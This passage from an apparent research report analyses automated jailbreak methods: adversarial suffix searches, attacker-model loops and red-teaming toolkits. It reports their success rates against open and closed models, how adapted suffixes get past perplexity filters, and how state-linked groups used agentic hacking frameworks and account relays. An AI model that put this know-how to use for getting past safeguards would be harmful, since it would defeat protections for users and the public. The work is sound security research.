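The makers' own figures are no more precise. Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used promptfoo and 130,000 were active each month. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* covered the same acquisition but put the number of developers at 125,000. It also counted just over 30 Fortune 500 companies as users, far fewer than the quarter of the list that OpenAI cited. *garak*'s makers give no number of users but report that many companies have built products on it.

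These figures show that companies use the toolkits widely, so finding one on a computer would not be suspicious in itself. They also suggest that nanoGCG is not widely used. A few hundred downloads a week is more than enough for every criminal group interested in it, but the number would probably be higher if many people had started running packaged suffix searches.

### Jailbreak tools in threat reports

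An investigation that names one of the tools would be better evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report identifies more than 15 pieces of publicly available software that attackers used or tried to use, including hacking agents, network scanners, account managers and a browser that disguises its user. But it does not mention GCG, nanoGCG, garak, PyRIT or promptfoo.

This absence carries some weight because Google was evidently willing to name tools, including obscure ones. The same report also describes attackers' jailbreaks, so a toolkit would have been relevant. But Google could only name tools it recognised, and a tool is hard to recognise when its output is readable prose.

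Neither Anthropic's 2026 report nor Maor's study of Trim describes an attacker using such a tool. This finding is limited to these threat reports. Court records or the contents of seized servers could still mention one of the tools.

Public discussion of the toolkits is mostly about defence. The social media posts about garak that Trendshift collected in October and November 2026 largely list recommended software for people who build or test AI systems. One exception is a Chinese-language post from 22 October about how open-source projects have cut the time an attack takes from months to days, which recommends tools for each stage of an intrusion. Trendshift counts it as a mention of garak, but the post is commentary and isn't evidence that anyone used garak in an attack.

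### Offensive agent frameworks in intrusions

Attackers have adopted offensive agent frameworks much more quickly than jailbreak toolkits. These frameworks let language models operate hacking tools with little supervision. Like the jailbreak toolkits, most of them began as software for penetration testers.

In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese state-linked attacker using two of them, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and a well-known East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker combined HexStrike with a separate memory system that recorded the target's exposed systems, so the agent could choose its next scanning tool based on what it had already found. Strix, which divides the work among several agents, looked for vulnerabilities and checked that they were real.

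Other attackers in the same report experimented with general-purpose agents in deliberately vulnerable practice environments. Google thinks they wanted to make their exploits more reliable before using them. Some also tried a public add-on for Claude's coding tool containing more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases from a Chinese bug-bounty platform. The add-on gives the model these cases as examples so that it reads code more like an experienced security researcher. These attackers worked on making models better at hacking, but they still used an expert persona to deal with refusals.

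#### ARTEX

The largest documented campaign involved ARTEX, an open-source framework in which several AI agents work on an intrusion together. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises research by the security company CrowdStrike on a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA. The group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October 2026. It ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and sometimes on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

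A person chose the direction of the attacks, and the agents did much of the work. The agents shared what they had learned, tried another route when blocked, and avoided computers with monitoring software. In one intrusion, they used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone.

The group began this campaign nine days after ARTEX's author withdrew the tool. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 8 October and reports an FBI alert that forks and a paid edition were still in use. One copy contained a backdoor, which would give someone else secret access to the computer running it. This suggests that whoever planted the backdoor expected people to keep downloading ARTEX.

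Security firms soon treated this as a wider problem. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised organisations on limiting the damage from ARTEX and similar frameworks. Two weeks later, Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warned that such tools lower the skill an attacker needs. Marchive (2026), in *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend*, dates the start of the wave to September in Asia and describes it as still spreading in December. Attackers had used HexStrike and Strix earlier, so September marks the point when these attacks became common.

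#### CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI

The Chinese security company ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI because attackers were abusing it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). ThreatBook had bought the project about two months earlier, in late September 2026. The project's GitHub page had told users to attack only systems that they owned or had permission to test.

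In one campaign, attackers used CyberStrikeAI against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. The security company Kaspersky found that they ran it after breaking in. They used it to go from exploring the network to controlling the whole domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers.

ThreatBook could not remove copies of the project that others had made. In October, the project had more than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks, and The Hacker News found independent forks still online after ThreatBook withdrew its own copy.

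There is less evidence on PentAGI. In late November, Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies named it in warnings about automated attacks, along with ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, CAIRN and DeepSeek Harness. The Hacker News' account of the warnings does not link PentAGI to a particular victim. The Italian agency said that, across the campaigns it observed, agents had combined minor weaknesses into serious attacks and written malicious code during the intrusion to avoid security software.

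CyberStrikeAI was about as popular as garak, which had about 10,000 stars and 1,500 forks a few weeks later. Both were free, public and intended for authorised testing. CyberStrikeAI's owner withdrew it because attackers' use of it had become so serious, but no comparable case involving garak has appeared. This is another reason not to measure misuse by stars and forks, and it suggests that attackers choose tools for their capabilities rather than their popularity.

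### Software for pooling and registering accounts

Attackers have also adopted public software that gets them more access to commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report describes this in unusual detail.

UNC5673, a Chinese group that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used a program called Claude-Relay-Service to combine several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Such a relay sits between the user and the AI companies and divides requests among the accounts. This can let members of a group share the costs and make it harder for a provider to see that the requests belong together. The group also used a second program with a similar purpose.

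Another Chinese group, UNC6201, tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Its makers claim that it automates every step, including the puzzles and text-message checks meant to keep bots out. An attacker can easily replace such an account after a ban.

Google describes this market as a way to bypass both safety guardrails and billing limits, but the programs it lists create, combine or manage accounts, or disguise the person using them. These functions do not make a model more willing to answer a request. The report's appendix classifies relays and registration scripts as ways of acquiring resources rather than as jailbreaks.

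Still, this software would help someone run an attacker-model loop against a commercial model. The loop's repeated attempts could quickly get an account banned, but a relay could spread them over many accounts, and a registration script could replace the accounts that the provider closed. At least one state-linked group already had such a relay, but Google does not report that the group ran a loop.

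### Do any of these tools search for jailbreaks?

The published descriptions of these tools do not mention a component that searches for jailbreaks. Google describes HexStrike and Strix as exploring networks and finding vulnerabilities. The Hacker News describes CyberStrikeAI as software for planning and running tests under human oversight and recording the results. Cisco Talos describes this kind of framework in general as performing reconnaissance, vulnerability testing and follow-on actions, all of which concern the victim's systems.

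Descriptions of a framework are weaker evidence than its code. One small function among hundreds might rephrase a request after a refusal, and a security firm writing about intrusions would have little reason to mention it. If the framework based the new wording on the model's replies, this would count as automated jailbreaking. Even checking the original code would not settle the question for every copy, because people can modify their forks.

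A framework may not need a component for getting past refusals. Its agents send the model a series of technical tasks, many of which would look the same in an authorised security test. Its operator can also choose the model, as VAPOR PANDA did when it ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek. If the chosen model rarely refuses such tasks, the component would be of little use.

### Skill and access as explanations

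Attackers can probably find jailbreak tools, since they get their hacking frameworks from the same site. If they rarely run jailbreak tools, there is probably another reason. People also recommend the two kinds of software together. A post on X from 6 November 2026, which Trendshift lists among garak's mentions, names ten tools for AI and security work, with garak, PyRIT and promptfoo as the first three and Strix ninth.

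Lack of skill is a better explanation but still a poor one for the toolkits. Connecting HexStrike to a separate memory system is probably harder than installing garak and running it against a model. Some of the attackers who use ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI may know very little, because the agents supply much of the expertise, as the Italian agency says of groups with little organisation. But even those attackers can download a program and connect it to a language model, which is most of what a toolkit requires.

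The number of tokens needed does not explain much either. A million tokens is a generous allowance for one run of an attacker-model loop with a few dozen attempts. At that rate, the tokens VAPOR PANDA's agents used to plan a single intrusion would have been enough for 1,400 runs.

The argument is weaker for suffix search. Running ARTEX over the internet on somebody else's model does not show that an attacker has the access, hardware or machine-learning skill that GCG requires. Gray Swan's package removes some of the programming, and the *Claudini* experiment suggests that coding agents could do more of it, but neither supplies the hardware. A lack of skill and equipment may therefore still be an obstacle for less capable criminals, but it is a less convincing explanation for state-backed groups, which have more money and technical staff.

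The difference in reported cases between the two kinds of tools is also partly due to what investigators can see. A hacking framework scans a victim's network and breaks into computers, which leaves evidence for security firms to find. A jailbreak tool leaves no such evidence with a victim, so hacking frameworks would be reported more often even if attackers used both kinds equally often.

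## Do automated attacks work on the models attackers want to use?

Automated attacks can break most open-weight models, but they are much less reliable on the newest closed models, which the attackers described in threat reports often want to use. In 2023, suffixes found on open-weight models got harmful replies from several closed models between a third and half of the time. In two studies from 2026, such suffixes almost always failed against GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Programs that send their attempts directly to the closed model do better, and one company says its program now finds more jailbreaks than people do in the same amount of time.

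### Attacks on open-weight models

GCG can use the full weights of any open-weight model, but it often fails on newer ones. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper about a defence against transferred attacks, reports that GCG succeeded on 77% of requests to a Mistral model but only 5% of requests to Llama-3-8B. WildGuard, a safety classifier, judged the replies. The paper attributes the 5% figure to Meta's safety training.

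Other searches do much better on the same model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on ten open-weight models with 300 harmful requests, and used a language model trained for the task to judge the results. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 9% of requests, while Andriushchenko and colleagues' method, a random search starting from a hand-written template, succeeded on 95%.

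GCG also improves with a better objective. In 2024, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* described a version whose loss also targets the model's internal tendency to refuse. This raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 2% to over 56%. GCG's poor results on Llama-3 therefore reflect GCG's limitations more than the model's resistance to automated attacks in general.

Attacks that produce readable text also work on these models. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study for the technology company Cisco, found weaknesses in all eight open-weight models it tested with automated single-turn and multi-turn attacks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

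### Transfer from open models to closed ones

The best-known evidence for transfer dates from 2023, when GCG's inventors tested suffixes they had found on the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco against closed models, using 388 harmful requests. They counted a reply as a success if it made a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes required human judgement. In the last column of the table, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked: three short ones and a longer one made by joining them.

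| Closed model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Claude 2 resisted nearly all of these suffixes, so even in 2023 an attacker could not assume that a suffix would work on every closed model. Longer searches could also make suffixes transfer less well by fitting them too closely to the models used to find them.

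The 2024 suffixes that suppress refusals transferred better to some models. They succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o, without using the probabilities that some providers return. These results are also dated, and the success rate was lowest on the newest of the three.

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, tested transferred GCG suffixes on two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The suffixes succeeded on 31% of requests to GPT-4.1, but asking directly for the harmful content already succeeded on 16%. The suffixes never succeeded on GPT-5.

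Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) got a similar result with a different task in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used GCG to optimise text around instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. An attack counted as successful if software confirmed that the agent had carried out the hidden instructions, for instance by sending an unauthorised message.

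The researchers found the strings using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and tested only the successful ones on other models. The strings worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22% to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models. Transfer therefore worked mainly between models from the same family, which helps an attacker only if the developer of the closed model has also published a similar open one.

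Two other papers from 2026 report better transfer, but mostly to older models. *SlotGCG* (2026) describes a version of GCG that chooses where in the request to insert the optimised tokens. The researchers found a universal set of tokens on Vicuna and tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a GPT model as judge. They report success rates similar to or higher than those of the 2023 suffixes. Gemini was also the exception in Hofer and colleagues' tests, which suggests some closed models remain more exposed than others.

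*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reports the newest result. Its generator, trained on 1,686 published GCG suffixes, produced suffixes that jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo on 99% of 100 requests and GPT-4o on 45%. None of the training suffixes came from the tested models. The generator takes 0.04 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.46 seconds for the strongest earlier generator in the comparison. But when the paper appeared in November 2026, GPT-4o was more than two years old and much weaker than the models attackers could choose from.

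The 45% also counts a request as a success if any of 100 suffixes worked. If each suffix had an independent 0.6% chance of working, at least one would work about 45% of the time (1 − 0.994<sup>100</sup>). Real suffixes are not independent, and some are much better than others, but a high success rate measured this way can still involve many failed attempts, which an attacker would have to send to the provider.

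Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, attributes the decline in transfer to growing differences in how companies train their models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about AI security, he says that attacks with nonsense tokens still work but transfer less well from open models. His explanation fits the finding that attacks transfer well between Qwen models. Closed models also have more filters around them than in 2023, so different training may not be the only reason for the decline.

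The main recent claim on the other side comes from Matt Fredrikson, one of GCG's inventors and the head of Gray Swan. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview published on 24 September 2026, covers jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson knows the subject unusually well because Gray Swan tests unreleased models for leading AI companies. However, CyberScoop's summary of the interview doesn't date the jailbreaks or name the systems, and the description also fits the 2023 GCG experiments. The interview is good evidence that transfer can work, but weak evidence about how often it works on late-2026 models.

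### How researchers count a success

Early studies of GCG often counted a reply as a jailbreak if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This test exaggerates how often attacks succeed. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared it with GPT-4o's judgement of whether each reply was harmful.

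| Model attacked with GCG | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% |

Suppose an attack produces ten replies. Three contain "I'm sorry", and four give the harmful instructions. Of the other three, one just repeats the question, one changes the subject, and one agrees to help but gives only general safety advice. The phrase test counts seven successes, although only four replies would help an attacker. Counting replies that open with agreement would also wrongly include the one that gives only safety advice.

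The phrase test can also count a successful attack as a failure, as it would if a reply apologised for a delay and then gave the instructions. The test doesn't work at all on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, because the model rarely uses the listed phrases even when it refuses.

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. The three models come from three companies and differ in more than size. The searches were also short. Each tested 20,000 suffixes (100 candidates in each of 200 steps), less than a tenth of the 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. A longer search might have done better on the largest model. GCG also succeeded more often on that model, 12.3% of the time, when the requests were for harmful code. This matters because many of the attackers in threat reports want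 code.

A language model is a better judge than a list of phrases, but it still makes mistakes. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and compared several judges with their labels. Their main judge matched these labels 92% of the time. It counted 4% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 18% of the real jailbreaks. One version of Llama Guard missed 52%.

A judge's small error rates matter most when jailbreaks are rare. If only ten of 1,000 replies from a well-protected model are real jailbreaks, a judge with Boreiko and colleagues' error rates would find about eight of them but also count about 40 harmless replies as jailbreaks. The reported success rate would be 4.8% instead of 1%. Rates of a few per cent on the strongest models therefore need a human check or a test that doesn't depend on a judge.

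Hofer and colleagues could measure this problem because their software checked what the agent had done. During the search, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, scored each attempt. When it predicted that an attack on GPT-5 had worked, it was right only 29% of the time. These errors would have wasted attempts by steering the search towards attacks that didn't work, but they didn't inflate the final figures.

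The success rate also depends on the number of tries. An attacker-model loop based on TAP succeeded in 4.7% of its tests against GPT-5. The researchers ran the search four times and tested each result six times, and for 30% of the tasks, at least one of these attempts worked. The 4.7% figure measures how reliable the attack is, but a patient attacker needs only one success, so the 30% figure is closer to what matters to them.

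### Perplexity filters and adapted suffixes

Gibberish should be easy for a provider to block, because it looks so unlike normal writing. Perplexity puts a number on this difference. If a language model gives a series of *n* tokens the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, the perplexity is

(1/*p*<sub>1</sub> × 1/*p*<sub>2</sub> × … × 1/*p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

For example, suppose three tokens in an ordinary sentence have probabilities of 1/5, 1/10 and 1/20. Their perplexity is (5 × 10 × 20)<sup>1/3</sup>, or 10. If three tokens of gibberish have probabilities of 1/10,000, 1/100,000 and 1/1,000,000, their perplexity is 100,000.

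Boreiko and colleagues built a simple filter from this idea. They counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion-token collection to estimate how likely each token is to follow the one before it. The filter blocks a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276. They chose that limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The filter reduced the success of plain GCG and random search to almost zero.

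The success rates of both attacks recovered once the researchers limited the programs to changes that would pass the filter, so that they searched for suffixes made of more common pairs of tokens. The table gives the average success rates over all ten models. AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST (a search that builds its suffix from likely words) were already designed to produce more natural text.

| Attack | Original, no filter | Adapted, with filter |
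|---|---|---|
| Random search with a hand-written template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The adapted suffix searches still beat the attacks designed for readability, so such a filter does not by itself explain why attackers would avoid suffixes. But part of random search's lead comes from the template, which a person wrote. An attacker would also need to know roughly where the provider had set the limit, whereas the researchers gave their programs full knowledge of the filter.

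A stricter filter would stop more attacks but block more legitimate users. When the researchers lowered the limit so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Even the lenient filter blocked 38% of the test requests when the researchers translated them into French and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English. A provider with customers around the world would have to build a different filter for those languages.

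The low figure for PAIR probably understates what attacker-model loops can do now, because better language models make better attackers, provided they don't refuse the task. Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral, a 2023 model, to write PAIR's prompts. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 as the attacker, and their TAP loop succeeded in 45% of tests against Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for GCG. When they replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-5-mini and looked for a single attack that would work on many tasks, TAP's success rate fell to 11%. With GPT-5 as the target, it fell from 4.7% to 0.4%.

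### How much computing the attacks need

Boreiko and colleagues compared attacks by counting the arithmetic operations needed to produce each one, since running time depends on the hardware and can be misleading. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, adding a filter raised the median number of operations random search needed from about 34 quadrillion to 52 quadrillion and lowered its success rate from 90% to 62%.

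A graphics processor that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would take about six minutes without the filter and nine with it. The filter reduced the chance of success but added little computing. When the researchers used Llama-2's own probabilities for the filter, the success rate was the same, but the attack needed 234 quadrillion operations, or about 39 minutes at the same speed. They warn that such a filter can make a model look safer in tests that limit computing than it would be against an attacker who could use more.

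In Hofer and colleagues' tests on a modern, high-end NVIDIA processor, GCG took about 1.5 hours to produce an attack for one task, and TAP took about 0.6 hours. To find one attack for many tasks, GCG took about 22 hours and TAP about 2.4 hours.

In the same experiments, GCG's gradients did not clearly help. In two of the test environments, a version that picked replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the version with gradients. The random version still needed the model's probabilities to decide which replacements to keep. This suggests that the probabilities are more useful to an attacker than the gradients, at least for this task.

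### What deployed defences remove

Most of the success rates above are for attacks on a model alone, but an AI company's customers use the model together with other software. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the reply. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an input classifier and counts a jailbreak as successful only if the harmful reply reaches the user. If a suffix works on 40 of 100 requests but the classifier blocks 36 of those 40, the attacker's success rate falls from 40% to 4%.

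Commercial filters affected Lian and colleagues' tests in this way. Besides GCG, they tried PAIR and TAP, which succeeded on 41% and 43% of requests to GPT-4.1 but on none to GPT-5. Their own method, which searches for a few readable words to add to the request, succeeded on 18.7% of requests to GPT-5. They believe that many more of their prompts worked on the model itself but that Microsoft's Azure platform blocked the reply. However, according to the error message they reproduce, the prompt had triggered the filter, so Azure may have stopped some of these requests before the model answered. In either case, an attacker using Azure would not receive an answer to the blocked request.

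The most thorough public test of classifiers was of Anthropic's defences. Outside testers spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. That averages nearly two attempts a minute, which suggests some testers used scripts. They did find jailbreaks that worked on particular requests, which could be enough for a criminal who wants only one answer.

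Providers protect some subjects better than others. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. On some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributes the improvement to companies' effort and investment, because more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. A fraudster asking for a phishing email may therefore face much weaker defences than someone asking about a biological virus.

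Providers can also monitor accounts and hide the token probabilities that a direct suffix search needs. The table shows what each deployed defence takes away from each family of attack, based on what the attacks need. How strongly a defence affects an attack depends on the provider.

| Defence | Suffix search | Attacker-model loop | Red-teaming toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Blocks obvious gibberish, but adapted suffixes may pass | Can block a prompt whose purpose is clear | Well-known stored prompts are easy to recognise |
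| Output classifier | Blocks the harmful reply even if the suffix worked | Blocks the reply and leaves the loop with little to learn from | Blocks the reply and makes most stored attacks score as failures |
| Account monitoring | Detects only the final attempts, because the search runs elsewhere | Can detect the whole series of attempts | Can easily detect a full scan |
| Hidden log-probabilities | Stops a direct search, but not transfer | Little effect | Little effect on stored prompts |

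Account monitoring is the hardest of these to assess from experiments, because none of the success rates in this section counts a closed account as a failure. A provider that bans a user after 20 suspicious requests could stop an attack that needs 100. The account relays described in Google's reports would make such bans less effective.

Researchers have also proposed training models to make suffix searches fail. Du and colleagues' defence steers the search towards suffixes that look promising but don't work, or that contain a recognisable pattern. In their tests, it reduced the average attack success rate to below 0.01%, and they could trace 87.9% of attacks. These tests don't show whether commercial providers use such defences.

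### People against programs

Programs now tend to do better than people in direct comparisons, at least on well-defined tasks. On Crucible, automated attempts solved a larger share of puzzles than manual ones, although the people who wrote scripts may have been more skilled. Gray Swan trains a family of models called Shade to attack other models. Its co-founder Zico Kolter says in Latent Space's June 2026 interview, *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, that Shade is now "quite a bit better" than people at breaking models and that it outperformed them in a recent competition.

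Fredrikson qualified this claim, saying that Shade finds more ways to break a model in a fixed time and on a specific set of tasks, but that he does not think it has reached superhuman level overall. Gray Swan sells automated testing, so both founders have an interest in promoting it. But Anthropic used Shade to test how well its models resist prompt injection, which suggests that at least one leading company finds it useful.

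Gray Swan still pays people to break AI systems, through prizes in its arena, which has a community of about 15,000. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company reopened the arena in October for attacks on AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes. If Shade could already find everything that people can, Gray Swan would have less reason to offer so much money, though it also gains training data and publicity from the contest.

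*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to each target succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences, and that human testers defeated all 12.

People's advantage depends on their ability to adapt. In Lian and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1, a collection of existing hand-written jailbreaks succeeded on only 4% of requests, compared with 16% for asking directly. The old prompts seem to have triggered the model's refusals or its filters. A person who changes the prompt after a refusal can do much better. In the 2023 experiments, one of GCG's inventors took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 even with a suffix, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, and got nearly all of them to work. These successes relied on both the program's suffix and the person's judgement.

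Outsiders can still jailbreak new models quickly. Wilson (2026) reports in *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks* that people got past at least some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 within about a week of its release in June. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model it tried. These cases show that models with strong defences can still be jailbroken, but they don't show that automation was necessary.

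The attacking model in a loop may itself refuse, as PAIR's designers suspected. Kolter says that frontier models are very poor at this work because their safety training interferes. Hofer and colleagues measured this with GPT-5-mini as the attacker. At first, 37% of the searches that found no working attack ended with nothing in the required format because the model had refused. In some other cases, the model wrote an attack that warned the target not to trust it. After the researchers presented the work as a defensive security test and changed the scoring, the 37% fell to 2%, although the model still wrote a refusal in the correct format 21% of the time.

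The strongest evidence that automated attacks can defeat modern defences is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. According to CNAS, it overcomes the protection that closed models had gained from keeping their parameters private. Cognitive Revolution describes it as a modern successor to the nonsense-token attacks, one that adapts to a closed model's responses instead of relying on transfer from other models. Gleave thinks most working jailbreaks rely mainly on social engineering and pressure, and that disguised or scrambled text helps a little. Gleave says the most powerful approach is to get most of the way with social engineering, then use an automated search to make the jailbreak reliable.

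## Why would an attacker write prompts by hand?

For someone who needs only a few harmful answers, writing a plausible request usually takes less effort than setting up a program to search for one. This economic argument comes from research on spam and malware filters. It explains much of how people jailbreak chatbots, but it also implies that they would automate if they needed enough answers or if hand-written prompts stopped working.

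### How people evaded earlier systems

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) made this argument about machine-learning systems that detect spam, phishing and malware. Thousands of papers had shown how to fool machine-learning models, often by using gradients to calculate a small change to the input. But when the researchers searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures, they found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then looked at how people had tried to evade real systems.

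A spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence, which check in turn whether the user is a program, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether its activity looks normal, and whether the content breaks the rules. Research attacks typically target only the content check. An attacker who quickly sent many variations of a post would probably fail at the first layer. A blocked attacker learns little, because Facebook does not reveal which layer blocked them and may respond differently to the same post. Professional spammers usually automate their posting because each post earns so little, but they use the automation to send posts rather than to search for wording.

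A security company gave the researchers records from its phishing detector, which examines images of web pages. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages imitating the most targeted websites. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Phishers had used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

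These pages are good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but weaker evidence that none of them used gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they could not be certain how anyone had made a particular page. Their sample may also have missed the most effective attacks, because it left out any page that the detector had confidently passed and no analyst had seen.

A 2021 contest shows that manual attacks do not always take the least effort. Contestants edited the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The organisers ranked them by number of successes and by how few queries they used. Four teams got perfect scores, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 9,982 had apparently automated its attempts, which put it last of the four but probably took little human effort. The winners, two scientists from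 the security company Kaspersky, said they had considered an automated attack but dropped the idea to save queries. If queries had not affected the ranking, automation might have been the sensible choice.

In the previous year's contest, which was about malware, the winning attackers hid each malicious program inside another program. This well-known trick got all 50 samples past every detector, including one that had stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted.

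Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a real attacker will choose the strategy that takes fewer resources, counting human time and expertise as well as computing. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that building a tool to produce varied attacks with no recognisable pattern took more resources than optimising an attack. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale.

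### Replies to the argument

Later work supports the complaint that researchers assume attackers have too much access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and send it inputs, the access a direct gradient attack requires. For attacks that don't need the model itself, 34.6% reported that outsiders had the required access.

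Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that the surveyed systems allow with the number that published black-box attacks need. The attacks in eight of 11 papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Most respondents allowed outsiders either no queries (about 37%) or unlimited queries (16%), and another 16% allowed fewer than 100. About 29%, including those with no limit, allowed at least 100, so most of the published attacks would have been possible against only a minority of the systems.

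These figures don't apply to chatbots. The survey took place in 2023 and excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Almost anyone can use public chatbots and open-weight models, so a lack of access explains hand-written jailbreaks less well than it explains handmade phishing pages.

Even if attackers don't compute gradients, they may still automate their attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack based on GCG. It answers the objection that real attackers don't use gradients by arguing that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones, which is nearly the same search. Hofer and colleagues' results with random replacements support this point. The economic argument therefore needs a reason why attackers would avoid automated searches of every kind.

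Repetition has made the original evidence look stronger than it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade such systems, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new investigation. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their own paper by saying that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet".

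They also discuss attackers for whom cost matters less. Comparing costs would not help much to predict the methods of a government willing to spend almost anything on an attack. But state hackers have budgets, and the groups in Google's reports mostly used the same cheap pretexts as other attackers.

### Sharing and repairing readable prompts

If attackers prefer methods that take little effort, they should favour prompts they can copy and repair without special skills. The shared jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues studied fit this expectation, because small changes in wording made the most effective ones succeed more often.

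A suffix is as easy to copy as a readable prompt but much harder to repair. When a role-play prompt stops working, the user can try a different character or a milder request. A suffix is made of meaningless tokens, so when it fails the user can't tell which ones to change, and would need to run the search again or wait for someone else to do it.

This does not explain a shortage of attacker-model loops, because their prompts are readable too. Readable prompts are also not always easy to repair. A program that produced replacements would have been useful to the forum members who complained about short-lived jailbreaks.

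### Requests that already look legitimate

Honest people also make many of the requests that can cause harm. In a 2026 description of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Prohibited" requests, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" includes breaking into systems and writing exploits, which professional testers also do. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and "benign" includes fixing simple flaws.

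Anthropic explains that, for high-risk requests, legitimate use differs from harmful use in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. A model usually cannot check either from the text of a conversation. An attacker can therefore make a false claim about either, as in persona prompts, or split the work so that each request falls into a safer category. Neither approach requires unusual wording, so a program that searches for it would add little.

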